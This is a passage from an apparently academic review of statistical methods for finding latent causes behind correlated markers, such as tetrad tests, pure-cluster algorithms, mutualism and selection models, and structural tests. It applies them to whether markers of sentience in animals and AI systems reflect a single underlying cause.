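Six markers form 20 triples. In the example, the triple {1, 2, 3} passes with marker 4, 5 or 6, because each set of four then has three markers of one process and one of the other. The triple {1, 2, 4} passes with marker 3 but fails with marker 5 or 6, because the set then has two markers of each process. All 18 triples that mix the two processes fail in the same way, leaving only {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Neither can grow, since adding marker 4 to the first, for example, would require {1, 2, 4} to be pure. FOFC therefore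 reports two clusters. With a single cause, all 20 triples would pass and grow into one cluster of six.

### Causal relations between the latent variables

Once the clusters are known, a search algorithm such as FCI can be used to look for causal relations between the latent variables. The algorithm requires tests of whether two latent variables are independent given others, and the pure markers make these tests possible even though the latent variables are not measured.

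Suppose that latent variable A influences B, and B influences C. To test whether A and C are independent given B, researchers put a marker of A and a marker of B in one group, and a marker of C and a different marker of B in the other. If B accounts for the whole connection, the two-by-two block of covariances between the groups has rank 1. With loadings of 0.7 and correlations of 0.5 between neighbouring latent variables, A and C correlate at 0.25. The determinant is then

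(0.49 × 0.25) × 0.49 − (0.49 × 0.5) × (0.49 × 0.5) = 0

If A also influenced C directly and raised their correlation to 0.5, the determinant would be 0.060. Conditioning on more latent variables requires larger blocks, with two markers of each conditioning variable.

FCI-MIMBuild, Silva and colleagues' version that uses FCI, can show that two latent variables share a further hidden cause. However, it relies on independences between latent variables, and Shea's case has only two latent variables, which are correlated. FCI-MIMBuild would join them with an o–o edge, leaving open whether the local process triggers the long-range one.

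### The assumptions

Silva and colleagues assume that the causal graph has no loops, that faithfulness holds, and that the systems are independent draws from one population. Three further assumptions matter most for markers of sentience.

Each marker must be a linear function of its causes plus noise. Linearity matters less for the relations between latent variables. If A and B are latent variables, the covariance of a marker of A and a marker of B is the product of their loadings and the covariance of A and B, even when A and B are related nonlinearly. Silva and colleagues mention a modified version of BuildPureClusters for nonlinearly related latent variables, although one of the three rules no longer works in that case. Li and colleagues' method also allows some kinds of nonlinear effect on the markers.

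The assumption that no marker causes a latent variable could fail if, for example, an internal model of attention helped to produce consciousness. Even when the assumption holds, the output may assign one of the correlated markers to a latent variable that does not influence it and only shares a hidden cause with it. Ni describes a 2026 method for linear, non-Gaussian data that allows any arrangement of latent variables, including feedback loops. It recovers a class of graphs that cannot be told apart using the data, rather than a single graph.

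BuildPureClusters and FOFC report a latent variable only if it has at least three pure markers. Some methods for non-Gaussian data need only two, and other algorithms look for clusters in which every marker depends on two latent variables.

### Simulations against factor analysis

Silva and colleagues compared BuildPureClusters with exploratory factor analysis, the standard way to look for latent variables when researchers have no model in mind. Factor analysis lets every factor influence every marker. The team added factors until the model fitted the data, then rotated them to make the loadings easier to interpret.

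Silva and colleagues built nine models by combining three causal structures for the latent variables with three sets of markers. Two of the structures had three latent variables and the third had four. When a latent variable had no causes of its own, noise made up about half the variance in its markers on average. They drew ten samples of each size (200, 1,000 and 10,000 cases) from every model.

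The table shows the lowest and highest average error across the causal structures and sample sizes. Errors are divided by the true number of latent variables, so an error of 1.00 would mean one false latent variable for every real one.

| Markers per latent variable | Invented, BuildPureClusters | Invented, factor analysis | Missed, BuildPureClusters | Missed, factor analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
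| Three, all pure | 0 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Five, two impure | 0 to 0.10 | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.03 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Six, three impure | 0 to 0.07 | 0.60 to 1.13 | 0 to 0.03 | 0 to 0.08 |

Factor analysis did well when all the markers were pure. When some were impure, it added factors to explain the extra correlations, and in the worst cases it produced more latent variables than existed. More data did not fix this. In one model with half its markers impure, the rate of false latent variables was still 0.97 with 10,000 cases. The rate for BuildPureClusters never exceeded 0.10 because it could discard impure markers. It also assigned at most 6% of markers to the wrong latent variable, compared with 11% to 92% for factor analysis.

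BuildPureClusters missed real latent variables mainly when each had exactly three markers. The highest miss rate, 0.17, occurred with three latent variables and 1,000 cases, which amounts to about one missed latent variable in every two samples. This is probably because the algorithm has to delete a latent variable if it wrongly discards one of its three markers. Five or six markers per suspected cause, even if some are impure, are therefore safer than three.

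Finding the relations between the latent variables took more data than finding the latent variables themselves. In the model with four latent variables and five markers each, three of the ten samples of 200 cases produced no false causal links, compared with eight of the ten samples of 10,000 cases.

None of the nine models had a single latent variable, so the simulations do not measure how often BuildPureClusters splits one cause into two. Ten pure markers of one cause form 210 sets of six, and a chance error in any of these sets could wrongly separate two markers. Silva and colleagues recognise this risk, so their practical version of the algorithm begins by separating markers in groups of three, which requires many tests to agree.

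*The Correlation Thresholding Algorithm for Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2025) examines a graph-based method that chooses the number of factors and the pattern of loadings together, rather than separately as in traditional factor analysis. In simulations, the method was reasonably robust to violations of its assumptions.

### A disputed factor in test anxiety

Silva and colleagues also ran BuildPureClusters on a 20-question survey of test anxiety, answered by 335 male grade 12 students in British Columbia. Earlier researchers had used factor analysis and found two factors, emotionality and worry. Emotionality covered physical symptoms such as a faster heartbeat, and worry covered more psychological ones. A model in which each question depended on only one of these factors did not fit the data, with a p-value of zero.

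BuildPureClusters kept 12 questions and found three latent variables. One was almost the same as emotionality, and the other two divided worry into what Silva and colleagues labelled "cares about achieving" and "self-defeating". This model fitted well (p = 0.47), and merging the two worry variables reduced the p-value to zero.

The result shows how an accepted factor can hide two causes, but the evidence for this particular split is limited. Only five of the worry questions remained, so one of the new latent variables had just two markers. Silva and colleagues usually require at least three. They made an exception here, but note that a latent variable with two markers might stand for more than one real cause. The p-value of 0.47 is also weaker support for the model than it appears, because the researchers tested the model on the same data the algorithm had used to select the questions.

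In a second study, 127 graduate students answered 61 questions about stress, depression and religious coping. The questionnaire designer's model failed its test. BuildPureClusters found three latent variables that matched the intended ones and produced a model that fitted the data (p = 0.28), but the algorithm kept only 12 of the 61 questions. Batteries of sentience markers usually have far fewer than 61 items, so losing a similar share might leave too few to use.

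### Small samples and curved effects

FOFC is less reliable when researchers have few systems. Tetrad's *FOFC*, a manual page for a causal discovery program, warns that the algorithm needs an adequate sample and is sensitive to weak loadings and highly correlated factors. In the six-marker example with 51 systems, a test of one tetrad difference at the 1% level fails to separate the two processes about 70% of the time. If the processes correlate at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the test fails about 90% of the time even with 201 systems. When the test fails, FOFC keeps mixed triples and tends to merge the two processes into one cluster.

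False rejections do less harm than false acceptances in a short battery. Suppose one cause produces all six markers, but the test wrongly rejects the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. FOFC discards the four triples in that set and ends with one cluster of four markers, such as {1, 2, 5, 6}, so it loses two markers but still reports one cause. But in a longer battery, several false rejections can leave two clusters that do not overlap. With 20 markers, each triple has to pass the test with each of the 17 other markers, so at the 1% level a pure triple would fail about 16% of the time if the tests were independent.

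Nonlinear effects cause errors that larger samples don't correct. Li and colleagues simulated models with 4 to 10 latent variables, related to their markers by various curves, in samples of 200 to 9,000. FOFC found the clusters more accurately with a new test than with the usual covariance test. They also scored how well several methods recovered the causal structure of the latent variables, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the markers levelled off at both ends, as scores do on a test that is too easy for some systems and too hard for others, the new method averaged 0.95, Silva and colleagues' method 0.21, and Kummerfeld and Ramsey's 0.11.

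The new test replaces covariances with a measure of local dependence. For a marker in one group and a marker in another, the test estimates how the logarithm of their joint probability density changes when both values change together. If one latent variable accounts for all the dependence between the groups, the matrix of these measures has rank 1 at every point. When effects are linear and distributions are normal, this rank condition reduces to the tetrad equations.

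The rank result holds exactly only for certain kinds of curve. For others, it works best when noise is low or the curvature is moderate. In samples of 3,000, clustering accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.71 as Li and colleagues increased the noise. They have not proved that the whole clustering procedure is correct. The test also requires smooth distributions, which rules out markers that are only present or absent.

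### Clusters with two causes, and causes behind causes

Every behavioural test of awareness might also depend on the ability to move, and every test of an AI system might also depend on the system's general capability. No marker would then be pure, so BuildPureClusters and FOFC would have no markers they could use. Kummerfeld, Ramsey and colleagues developed FindTwoFactorClusters for measurement models in which each marker has two latent causes, in *Causal Clustering for 2-Factor Measurement Models* (2014).

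FTFC uses six markers at a time, where FOFC uses four. If all six depend on the same two latent variables and on nothing else in common, the three-by-three block of covariances between any three of them and the other three has rank 2, so its determinant is zero. There are ten ways to split six markers into two groups of three. According to Tetrad's manual page *FTFC*, the algorithm needs larger samples than methods based on tetrads. It can also overcount latent variables. Wang points out that it would find two behind the markers in Sullivant and colleagues' spider-shaped graph, which has only one. Tetrad's *Latent Clusters* describes another method in the program, which looks for one-factor clusters first, then two-factor clusters, and then larger ones among the markers left over.

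Latent variables can also have latent causes. Suppose a general process influences four specific processes, each with three markers. FOFC would report four causes, because two markers of the same process correlate more strongly than the general process alone can explain. But four markers, one from each process, pass all three tetrad tests, because only the general process connects them. Hierarchical methods use rank constraints of this kind to find latent variables that have no markers of their own.

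A set of markers can therefore have both one cause and several, at different levels. If sentience were the general process, an algorithm that looked only for pure clusters would count the specific processes that sentience causes but miss sentience itself. Researchers who use only covariances need at least four specific causes to test for a general one, so Shea's two processes are too few. Even three are not enough, because a single factor can usually reproduce the positive correlations among them exactly.

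### Using distributions that are not normal

Covariances fully describe how normally distributed markers depend on one another. When markers are not normally distributed, their joint distribution contains more information, which researchers can use to find latent variables with fewer markers. The method in *Triad Constraints for Learning Causal Structure of Latent Variables* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) requires only two pure markers for each latent variable, provided that the effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed.

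Their test takes three markers, i, j and k, and calculates

E = Xᵢ − [cov(i,k)/cov(j,k)] × Xⱼ

E is always uncorrelated with marker k, but the test checks whether it is fully independent of marker k. If i and j are pure markers of the same latent variable, the ratio of covariances equals the ratio of their loadings, so the latent variable cancels out. Only the noise of i and j remains in E, and marker k is independent of that noise. If two markers pass this test with every other marker, they belong to the same cluster.

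The test can also show which latent variable causes the other. For example, the local process might drive the long-range one, with no hidden cause behind both. If i is a marker of the long-range process and j and k are markers of the local process, the local process cancels out of E, and the test finds that E and marker k are independent. If i is a marker of the local process and j and k are markers of the long-range process, the cancellation is incomplete, so E and marker k share some random influences. They are uncorrelated but still dependent, unless those influences are normally distributed. FCI-MIMBuild could not determine the direction of causation from the six correlations in Shea's case, but Cai and colleagues' method could do so with only four markers.

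The count of latent variables is less reliable if markers influence one another. Cai and colleagues give an example in which one marker directly affects another, and their algorithm represents this influence with an extra latent variable. The direction test also needs clearly non-normal distributions. Ni warns that noise close to normal provides little information about direction in a finite sample.

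A related condition, generalized independent noise, extends the reasoning to groups of markers. Ni explains that it can help recover causal graphs of latent variables when effects are linear and noise is non-Gaussian. *Causal discovery of 1-factor measurement models in linear latent variable models* sets out what researchers can learn from pure markers when they do not know the shape of the distributions.

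Other methods use higher-order cumulants, which extend covariance to products of three or more deviations from the mean. Suppose that a latent variable L has a skewed distribution and that every variable has a mean of zero. If L is the only common cause of markers 1 and 2, then

the average of X₁²X₂ = λ₁²λ₂ × the average of L³

the average of X₁X₂² = λ₁λ₂² × the average of L³

The first average divided by the second is λ₁/λ₂. If L also causes marker 3, cov(1,3)/cov(2,3) has the same value. A single cause therefore implies an equation that researchers can check with three markers, whereas tetrads need four. These averages vary more from sample to sample than covariances do, because a few extreme systems can dominate them.

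### Tensor ranks for discrete markers

For markers with a few categories, researchers can replace the covariance matrix with the table of joint probabilities. Suppose that two markers each have three levels, and that a latent variable divides the systems into two equal classes. In one class, the probabilities of a low, middle and high score are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the other they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the markers are independent within each class, their joint probabilities are

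| | Marker 2 low | Marker 2 middle | Marker 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker 1 low | 0.185 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| Marker 1 middle | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| Marker 1 high | 0.060 | 0.105 | 0.185 |

The middle row is 3/7 of the sum of the other two, so the table has rank 2. With three or more markers, the table becomes a multidimensional array called a tensor. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of classes that can reproduce the probabilities if negative weights are allowed, so it cannot exceed the true number of classes. Ni notes that this approach keeps information that covariances can lose.

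However, the rank limits the number of classes, not the number of causes. Two latent variables with two classes each divide the systems into four groups, and so does one latent variable with four classes. Either can produce a table of rank 4. Algorithms have to compare the ranks for different sets of markers to tell these cases apart.

### What remains unsolved

In an October 2026 review, Ni treats recovering latent variables as harder than finding causal relations between measured ones, because it requires extra assumptions about how the latent variables affect the measurements. Without these assumptions, researchers can rotate the factors, replacing them with mixtures of the originals that fit the covariances equally well but influence different markers. Purity, rank constraints and non-Gaussian noise each limit these rotations in a different way.

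Newer algorithms have made the search more flexible. Some score each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, instead of relying on a long series of separate tests. But Ni still lists three problems for future research: measuring uncertainty, handling populations that mix different kinds of system, and handling discrete data, feedback and hidden causes together. Data on sentience markers could involve all of these problems at once, since researchers record many markers only as present or absent, the markers may reinforce one another, and the systems range from animals to language models.

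## Other structures that pass the same tests

A single latent cause implies the tetrad equations, but they can also result from direct influences among the markers, biased sampling, or large numbers of small overlapping causes. The dispute over these alternatives began with Spearman's general factor of intelligence, g.

### Thomson's sampling model

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, built ten imaginary mental tests out of 145 dice. Each die stood for one element of ability, and a test's score was the total of its dice. 109 dice belonged to one test each and 36 belonged to between two and five tests, so no die affected all ten. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. For example, two tests with 20 and 21 dice shared five, so their correlation is 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24.

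Thomson and some students threw the full set 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion at the time compared the columns of the correlation table and should have been close to 1 if there was a general factor. It was 1.04, and a stricter version was 1.01. Thomson also made a correlation table that did come from a general factor. The two tables differed by 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that an experiment would need more than 1,000 subjects to tell them apart.

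Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, but later let chance determine them. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a critical account of the dispute, describes the mature version of his model, in which the mind contains many independent elements that Thomson called bonds. Each test draws on these bonds at random, and some tests draw on a larger share than others.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements and four tests use 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of them. Tests 1 and 2 use 640 and 490 elements and share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 1,000 = 314, so their correlation is 314/√(640 × 490) = 0.56. In general, the expected correlation of two tests is √p₁ × √p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the elements they use. The square roots for the four tests are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so the expected correlations are exactly those of a one-factor model with these loadings, even though only about 28 of the 1,000 elements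 affect all four tests.

The overlaps vary by chance, so the tetrad differences are close to zero but not exactly zero. In this example, the difference between r₁₂ × r₃₄ and r₁₃ × r₂₄ is typically about 0.017, which is also its standard error in a study of 1,000 systems with a single factor. The two values are equal when there are as many elements as systems, whatever share of the elements each marker uses. A tetrad test on four markers can therefore detect Thomson's model only if the study has many more systems than there are elements.

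*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the theory. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes the bonds model and Spearman's model as statistically indistinguishable, although they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of research notes, suggests looking at the geometry of expected scores instead of correlations. The expected scores of all systems lie along a line if there is one factor and pure noise, but they can lie anywhere in Thomson's model if there are more elements than tests. Researchers could estimate expected scores by testing each system repeatedly. However, a one-factor model also allows each marker a stable component of its own, which would move systems off the line too, so this works only if everything specific to a marker is measurement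 error.

### Spearman's reply

Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, objected that the model would make people nearly equal. If everyone had a fair throw of the dice for each of very many elements, good and bad luck would largely cancel out across a wide range of tasks. If each person's score were the total of 1,000 dice, scores would average 3,500 with a standard deviation of 54, so about 95% of people would score within 3% of the average. Spearman thought nothing could be more opposed to the known facts.

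This objection is weaker than Spearman believed, because most test scores have no meaningful zero point. Without one, nobody can tell whether people differ by 3% or 300%, and correlations are the same either way. According to Tredoux, Thomson replied that people might differ in the average quality of their elements. But a quality shared by all of a person's elements would itself be a general factor, so Thomson concedes too much.

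Tredoux makes a better criticism, that the correlations depend not only on chance but also on the assumption that any element can help with any test. Under that assumption, each element is a small piece of general ability. Applied to markers of sentience, the model would require one pool of elements to serve traits as different as meta-memory and responses to pain. Evidence other than correlations can count against the model. The psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen argued that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to overlapping elements should impair abilities generally.

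Spearman also worked out when several causes would look like one. Suppose that ability and zeal both affect test scores. The tetrad equations hold if the two influence every test in the same ratio, but fail if some tests depend more on ability and others more on zeal. When the ratio is constant, the same weighted sum of ability and zeal affects all the scores, just as a single cause would. Two latent causes that affected every marker of sentience in the same ratio would therefore look like one cause, however many markers researchers added.

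### Mutual reinforcement

Traits can also become correlated by helping one another develop. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child to learn better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, call this mutualism and represent it with equations that ecologists use for cooperating species:

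dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i and aᵢ controls how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength with which ability j supports it. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the support it receives from the others.

Take four abilities that support one another with a strength of 0.2, and let their limits be unrelated and equally variable. Solving the four equations gives

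x₁ = 1.25K₁ + 0.42(K₂ + K₃ + K₄)

and the same pattern for the others. Every ability now depends on all four limits, so every pair correlates at 0.67. The three tetrad products are all 0.44, exactly as if one latent variable had a loading of 0.82 on each ability.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. The limits on these abilities were unrelated, and each ability supported every other with a strength of 0.05. The correlations between abilities were about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. The results were very similar when the strengths were drawn at random, with about 5% of them negative. People with a higher weighted sum of limits did better overall, but this sum is not a common cause. It may be high in one person because of an unusually high limit for memory, and in another because of one for language ability.

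If the interactions in a mutualism model are all equally strong and the growth limits all have the same variance, the model implies the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. No test that uses only covariances measured at one time can then distinguish the two models, even with unlimited data.

### Separating mutualism from a common cause

Uneven patterns of support are easier to detect. Suppose that each of four abilities supports only its two neighbours in a ring, again with a strength of 0.2. Neighbours then correlate at 0.43 and opposite abilities at 0.24. Two of the tetrad products are 0.184 and the third is 0.059, so the one-factor model fails. A model with two correlated factors, each with two positively loaded markers, can't produce this pattern either, because it makes one product larger than the other two.

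Partial correlations can also help distinguish a one-factor model from a network. In a one-factor model with positive loadings, the partial correlation of two markers given all the others is always positive and smaller than their ordinary correlation. In the ring, opposite abilities correlate at 0.24 but have a partial correlation of −0.07. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2019) bases a test on differences of this kind. The test compares how probable the data are under a one-factor model and under a sparse network, in which many pairs of traits have no direct link. If every trait supports every other, the network is not sparse and the method loses its main advantage.

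Data on development may be more informative. In the mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they grow, and their starting levels do not affect where they end. Van der Maas and colleagues say that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for their model. They cite a 1949 study by Nancy Bayley that found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years and at age 18. Her result fits mutualism, but it would also occur if infant tests measured different abilities from adult tests. Van der Maas and colleagues think the best refutation would be to find a measurable variable, such as a property of the brain, that correlates perfectly with the general factor.

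Finer measurement could distinguish mutualism from Thomson's model. In Thomson's model, tests correlate only because they draw on the same elements, so separate measures of each element would be uncorrelated. Under mutualism, the basic processes themselves become correlated during development, so separate measures of them would still correlate.

Loadings are a poor guide to which trait most influences the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one system in which ability 16 strongly influenced all the other abilities and another in which all the others strongly influenced it. Ability 16 had the highest loading in both. The marker of sentience with the highest loading could therefore be the main influence on the other markers or the one they influence most.

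*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how this approach has been extended from abilities to attitudes and psychiatric symptoms. It could plausibly apply to markers of sentience too, and a cluster produced this way could still be a natural kind in Bayne and Shea's broad sense.

### Selection

*Three representations of the Ising model* proves that, for yes/no traits, a standard network model of mutual influences has the same distribution as a model of selection, in which the traits are causes observed only when all of their common effects are present.

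Selection can also create tetrad equations among normally distributed traits that have nothing to do with one another. Dai and colleagues start with four independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, and calculate

Y = X₁ − 2X₂ + 3X₃ − 4X₄

They keep only the cases in which Y is between 3 and 10, which is about 26% of them. Among these cases, the theoretical covariances are:

| Variables | Product of their weights | Covariance after selection |
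|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −2 | 0.059 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | −0.088 |
| 1 and 4 | −4 | 0.118 |
| 2 and 3 | −6 | 0.177 |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | −0.236 |
| 3 and 4 | −12 | 0.353 |

All three tetrad products are 0.0208. If Y is held at one exact value, the other variables must offset a higher X₁. For normal variables, the covariance of any two is then −wᵢwⱼ/30 at every value of Y, where the ws are their weights and 30 is the variance of Y. Letting Y vary between 3 and 10 adds back a smaller multiple of wᵢwⱼ, because each variable's mean changes linearly with Y. The total is −0.0294wᵢwⱼ. The covariance in the one-factor model, λᵢλⱼφ, has the same form, so the tetrad differences vanish for the same algebraic reason.

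The signs of the correlations provide a partial check. Among any three variables, at least two have weights of the same sign, and keeping only cases within a single range of Y makes their covariance negative. This kind of selection therefore cannot make three or more unrelated traits all correlate positively, but keeping both extremes of Y can. If four unrelated traits have equal weights and researchers study only systems whose total is more than 1.5 standard deviations above or below the average, every pair of traits correlates at 0.42 and all the tetrad differences vanish. Studying mainly very clever and very simple species could create a cluster of markers in this way.

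Dai and colleagues generalise the result to blocks of any size and to several selection criteria at once. The rank of a block of covariances after selection equals the rank of a larger block in the unselected population, minus the number of selection variables. The larger block is formed by adding the selection variables to both groups. In the example, the larger block has rank 2 and there is one selection variable, so the rank after selection is 1. Selection may be noisy, and the noise can have any distribution. The traits must be normally distributed before selection, because otherwise their covariances can differ from one value of Y to the next, and the rank may rise.

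### When the data can reveal selection

Ranks alone cannot distinguish one latent cause of four markers from selection on a weighted sum of them, because every block has the same rank in both cases. In other structures, conditional independences can reveal selection. Suppose markers 1 and 4 are independent given 2 and 3, markers 2 and 3 are independent given 1 and 4, and there are no other independences. If the causal graph has no loops, selection involving all four markers must have occurred.

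Ranks can reveal selection even when there are no independences among the observed variables. Dai and colleagues show this with the spider-shaped graph, in which a latent variable in the middle connects two groups of markers but the block between the groups has rank 2. Suppose there are also two latent variables on each side. One form of selection raises the rank between the groups from 2 to 3. Another lowers the rank from 5 to 4 between two sets that each contain markers from both groups. In each case the other ranks stay the same, and no graph without selection can produce that combination of ranks.

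Nobody has yet worked out a general rule for which graphs imply the same ranks, so although researchers can recognise selection in particular examples, they have no complete procedure for deciding whether a given set of ranks requires it.

Researchers who already know which markers belong to which latent variable can use rank tests of independence between the latent variables to run FCI on them. These tests still work when selection acts on the latent variables and each has enough pure markers. In simulations with 5 to 20 latent variables, this method made fewer errors than three algorithms that used a single marker to represent each latent variable. Dai and colleagues gave the new method the correct clusters, which favoured it in the comparison.

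They also applied the method to the World Values Survey, using 259 questions grouped under 13 variables. In Canada, China and Germany, the results suggested that social trust affected who was in the sample, perhaps because more trusting people are more willing to answer questionnaires. In a personality data set of about 20,000 people, agreeableness seemed to have the same effect. Both explanations are plausible, but there were no data on non-respondents to test them. Researchers would also need data on unreleased AI models, since developers choose which models to release partly by their test results.

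### General causes and group causes

When a general cause affects the markers only through several group causes, the arrangement is called a second-order model. In a bifactor model, the general cause influences every marker directly, and separate group causes, unrelated to it and to one another, add correlations within each group:

Second-order: Xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ, with F = γG + d

Bifactor: Xᵢ = aᵢG + bᵢS + eᵢ

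G is the general cause, F and S are group causes, and d is the part of F that does not come from G.

Substituting the formula for F into the second-order model gives Xᵢ = λᵢγG + λᵢd + eᵢ. This is a bifactor model with the restriction that the ratio of general to group influence is the same for every marker in a group. Researchers often choose between the second-order and bifactor models by comparing how well they fit. In a discussion of general factors in psychopathology, Van Bork et al. warn that the models are nearly indistinguishable statistically, so small chance differences between samples can lead researchers to very different theories.

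Tetrads on carefully chosen submodels can examine one part of the structure at a time:

- Take one marker from each of four groups. All three tetrad differences vanish under both models. If they do not, one general cause cannot explain the correlations between the groups.
- Take two markers from one group and two from another. Two of the tetrad differences should not vanish under either model.
- Take three markers from one group and one from another. All three differences vanish under a second-order model, but generally not under a bifactor model.

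The last submodel cannot reveal a second group cause, but it is the one that distinguishes the second-order model from the bifactor model. Suppose that in the second-order model, three markers have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the group cause, which correlates at 0.8 with the general cause. In the bifactor model, suppose the three markers have loadings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on the general cause and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on the group cause. In both models, the outside marker, marker 4, correlates at 0.5 with the general cause.

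| Product | Second-order | Bifactor |
|---|---|---|
| r₁₂ × r₃₄ | 0.134 | 0.090 |
| r₁₃ × r₂₄ | 0.134 | 0.105 |
| r₁₄ × r₂₃ | 0.134 | 0.150 |

The largest of the bifactor differences is 0.060, and a study would need about 700 systems for it to be three standard errors from zero. It would need far more if the ratio of the two influences were nearly the same in every marker, and if the ratio were identical, covariances could not distinguish the models.

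The difference also affects algorithms that look for pure clusters. These algorithms can find the groups under a second-order model, but under a bifactor model no marker is pure, so they may discard most of the markers. Keeping only one marker from each group restores purity, but the remaining markers then reveal only the general cause, not the group causes.

A good fit for either model does not rule out mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated four groups of four abilities that supported each other, with a strength of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. Models with one, two or three factors fitted poorly. A model with four group factors and a general factor fitted well (p = 0.67), although the simulation contained no latent cause at any level.

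### Rejected and unrejected one-factor models

A clear rejection means that no single latent variable with linear effects and independent noise accounts for all the correlations. Sentience could still be a common cause of all the markers, with the misfit coming from additional causes shared by only some markers, nonlinear effects, or direct influences between markers. The sets of four markers that fail the test can help locate the problem. If they all contain the same two markers, those two probably share an extra connection. If the markers can be split into two groups so that every failing set has two from each, separate causes for the groups are more likely.

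When a one-factor model passes a test with enough systems to detect plausible alternatives, researchers can reasonably summarise the markers with a single score and use some markers to predict others in similar systems. Van der Maas and colleagues accept such uses of the general factor in intelligence research, provided nobody assumes that it corresponds to a single underlying process.

Predictions about different kinds of system need more support. Shea takes a single cluster as good evidence that consciousness and global availability always occur together. But if the markers cluster because they reinforced one another during development, a system that acquired them in some other way could have some without the others. If the cluster results from how researchers chose which systems to study, it may not exist outside those systems.

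Treating the latent variable as a cause requires a further assumption. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* distinguishes a basic one-factor model, which only describes how the markers relate to one another, from a structural one. In the structural model, the markers have no effects of their own, and earlier causes can influence them only through the latent variable. Any outside variable must therefore be independent of the markers among systems with the same value of the latent variable. Data on outside variables can contradict this even when every tetrad difference vanishes.

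## Interventions and outside variables as a further test

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) showed that researchers can test whether outside variables relate to the markers only through the latent variable. The test requires data on at least one outside variable, but researchers don't have to measure the latent variable.

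### Shifts in proportion to loadings

Let Z be an outside variable, such as a drug treatment, a training method or survival four years later. The theorem has two conditions. Each marker follows the linear model Xᵢ = λᵢL + eᵢ, and Z is independent of the markers among systems with the same value of L. Then, for any two markers i and j and any two values of Z,

λᵢ × (shift in Xⱼ) = λⱼ × (shift in Xᵢ)

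where a marker's shift is the difference between its averages at the two values of Z.

Among systems with the same L, the average of Xᵢ is λᵢL, whatever the value of Z. If changing Z lowers the average of L by some amount, it lowers the average of Xᵢ by λᵢ times that amount. Dividing a marker's shift by its loading gives the shift in L, so the result must be the same for every marker.

Suppose two markers have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, and an intervention lowers the first by 0.4. If the structural interpretation is true, the latent variable must have fallen by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the second marker must fall by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the second marker stays the same, or falls as far as the first, the interpretation is false, however well the one-factor model fits the correlations. VanderWeele makes the same point about randomised interventions in *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020),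 and notes that a one-factor model could fit even if only the markers, and not the latent variable, had causal effects.

Z can be an intervention, a later outcome, or a variable that only shares a cause with L. The same ratios must hold in each case, so researchers don't need to adjust for confounding before running the test.

The theorem is closely related to the tetrad equations. If Z has two values, the covariance of a marker with Z is the marker's shift times a constant that is the same for every marker. So cov(1,Z)/cov(2,Z) equals λ₁/λ₂, and a third marker gives the same ratio, cov(1,3)/cov(2,3). Cross-multiplying gives

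cov(1,Z)cov(2,3) = cov(2,Z)cov(1,3)

which is a tetrad equation with Z in place of the fourth marker.

Outside variables can reveal causes that the markers' covariances do not. For example, three markers of one factor and one marker of another pass every tetrad test. But suppose the second factor does not influence the first, and an intervention lowers only the second factor, by 0.5. If the fourth marker loads 0.5 on the second factor, it falls by 0.25 while the other three do not change, which a single cause cannot explain.

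VanderWeele and Vansteelandt give two versions of the test. The first estimates the loadings from the correlations among at least three markers, then checks whether the same shifts in L can account for the shifts in every marker. In large samples, its statistic follows a chi-square distribution with (d − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom, where d is the number of markers and p is the number of values Z takes. Correlated noise terms distort the estimated loadings, so this version can reject the structural interpretation for that reason alone.

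The second version does not use loadings and works with only two markers, but Z needs at least three values. Suppose one training method lowers markers 1 and 2 by 0.4 and 0.2 compared with the standard method. Another method may lower them by 0.6 and 0.3, but the ratio must still be 2 to 1. With d markers and p values of Z, this version has (d − 1)(p − 2) degrees of freedom.

Either test may need a large sample. Suppose the loadings are again 0.8 and 0.4, each marker has a standard deviation of 1, and a random half of the systems receive the intervention. If the first marker falls by 0.4 and the second does not change, researchers need about 840 systems for the discrepancy to be three standard errors from zero, even if they already know the loadings.

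### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both versions to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to rate five statements from 1 to 7. Earlier factor analyses had supported a single factor. Among 12,998 participants in the US Health and Retirement Study, the risk of dying over the next four years was 0.74 times as high for people who scored in the top third of the scale as for those in the bottom third.

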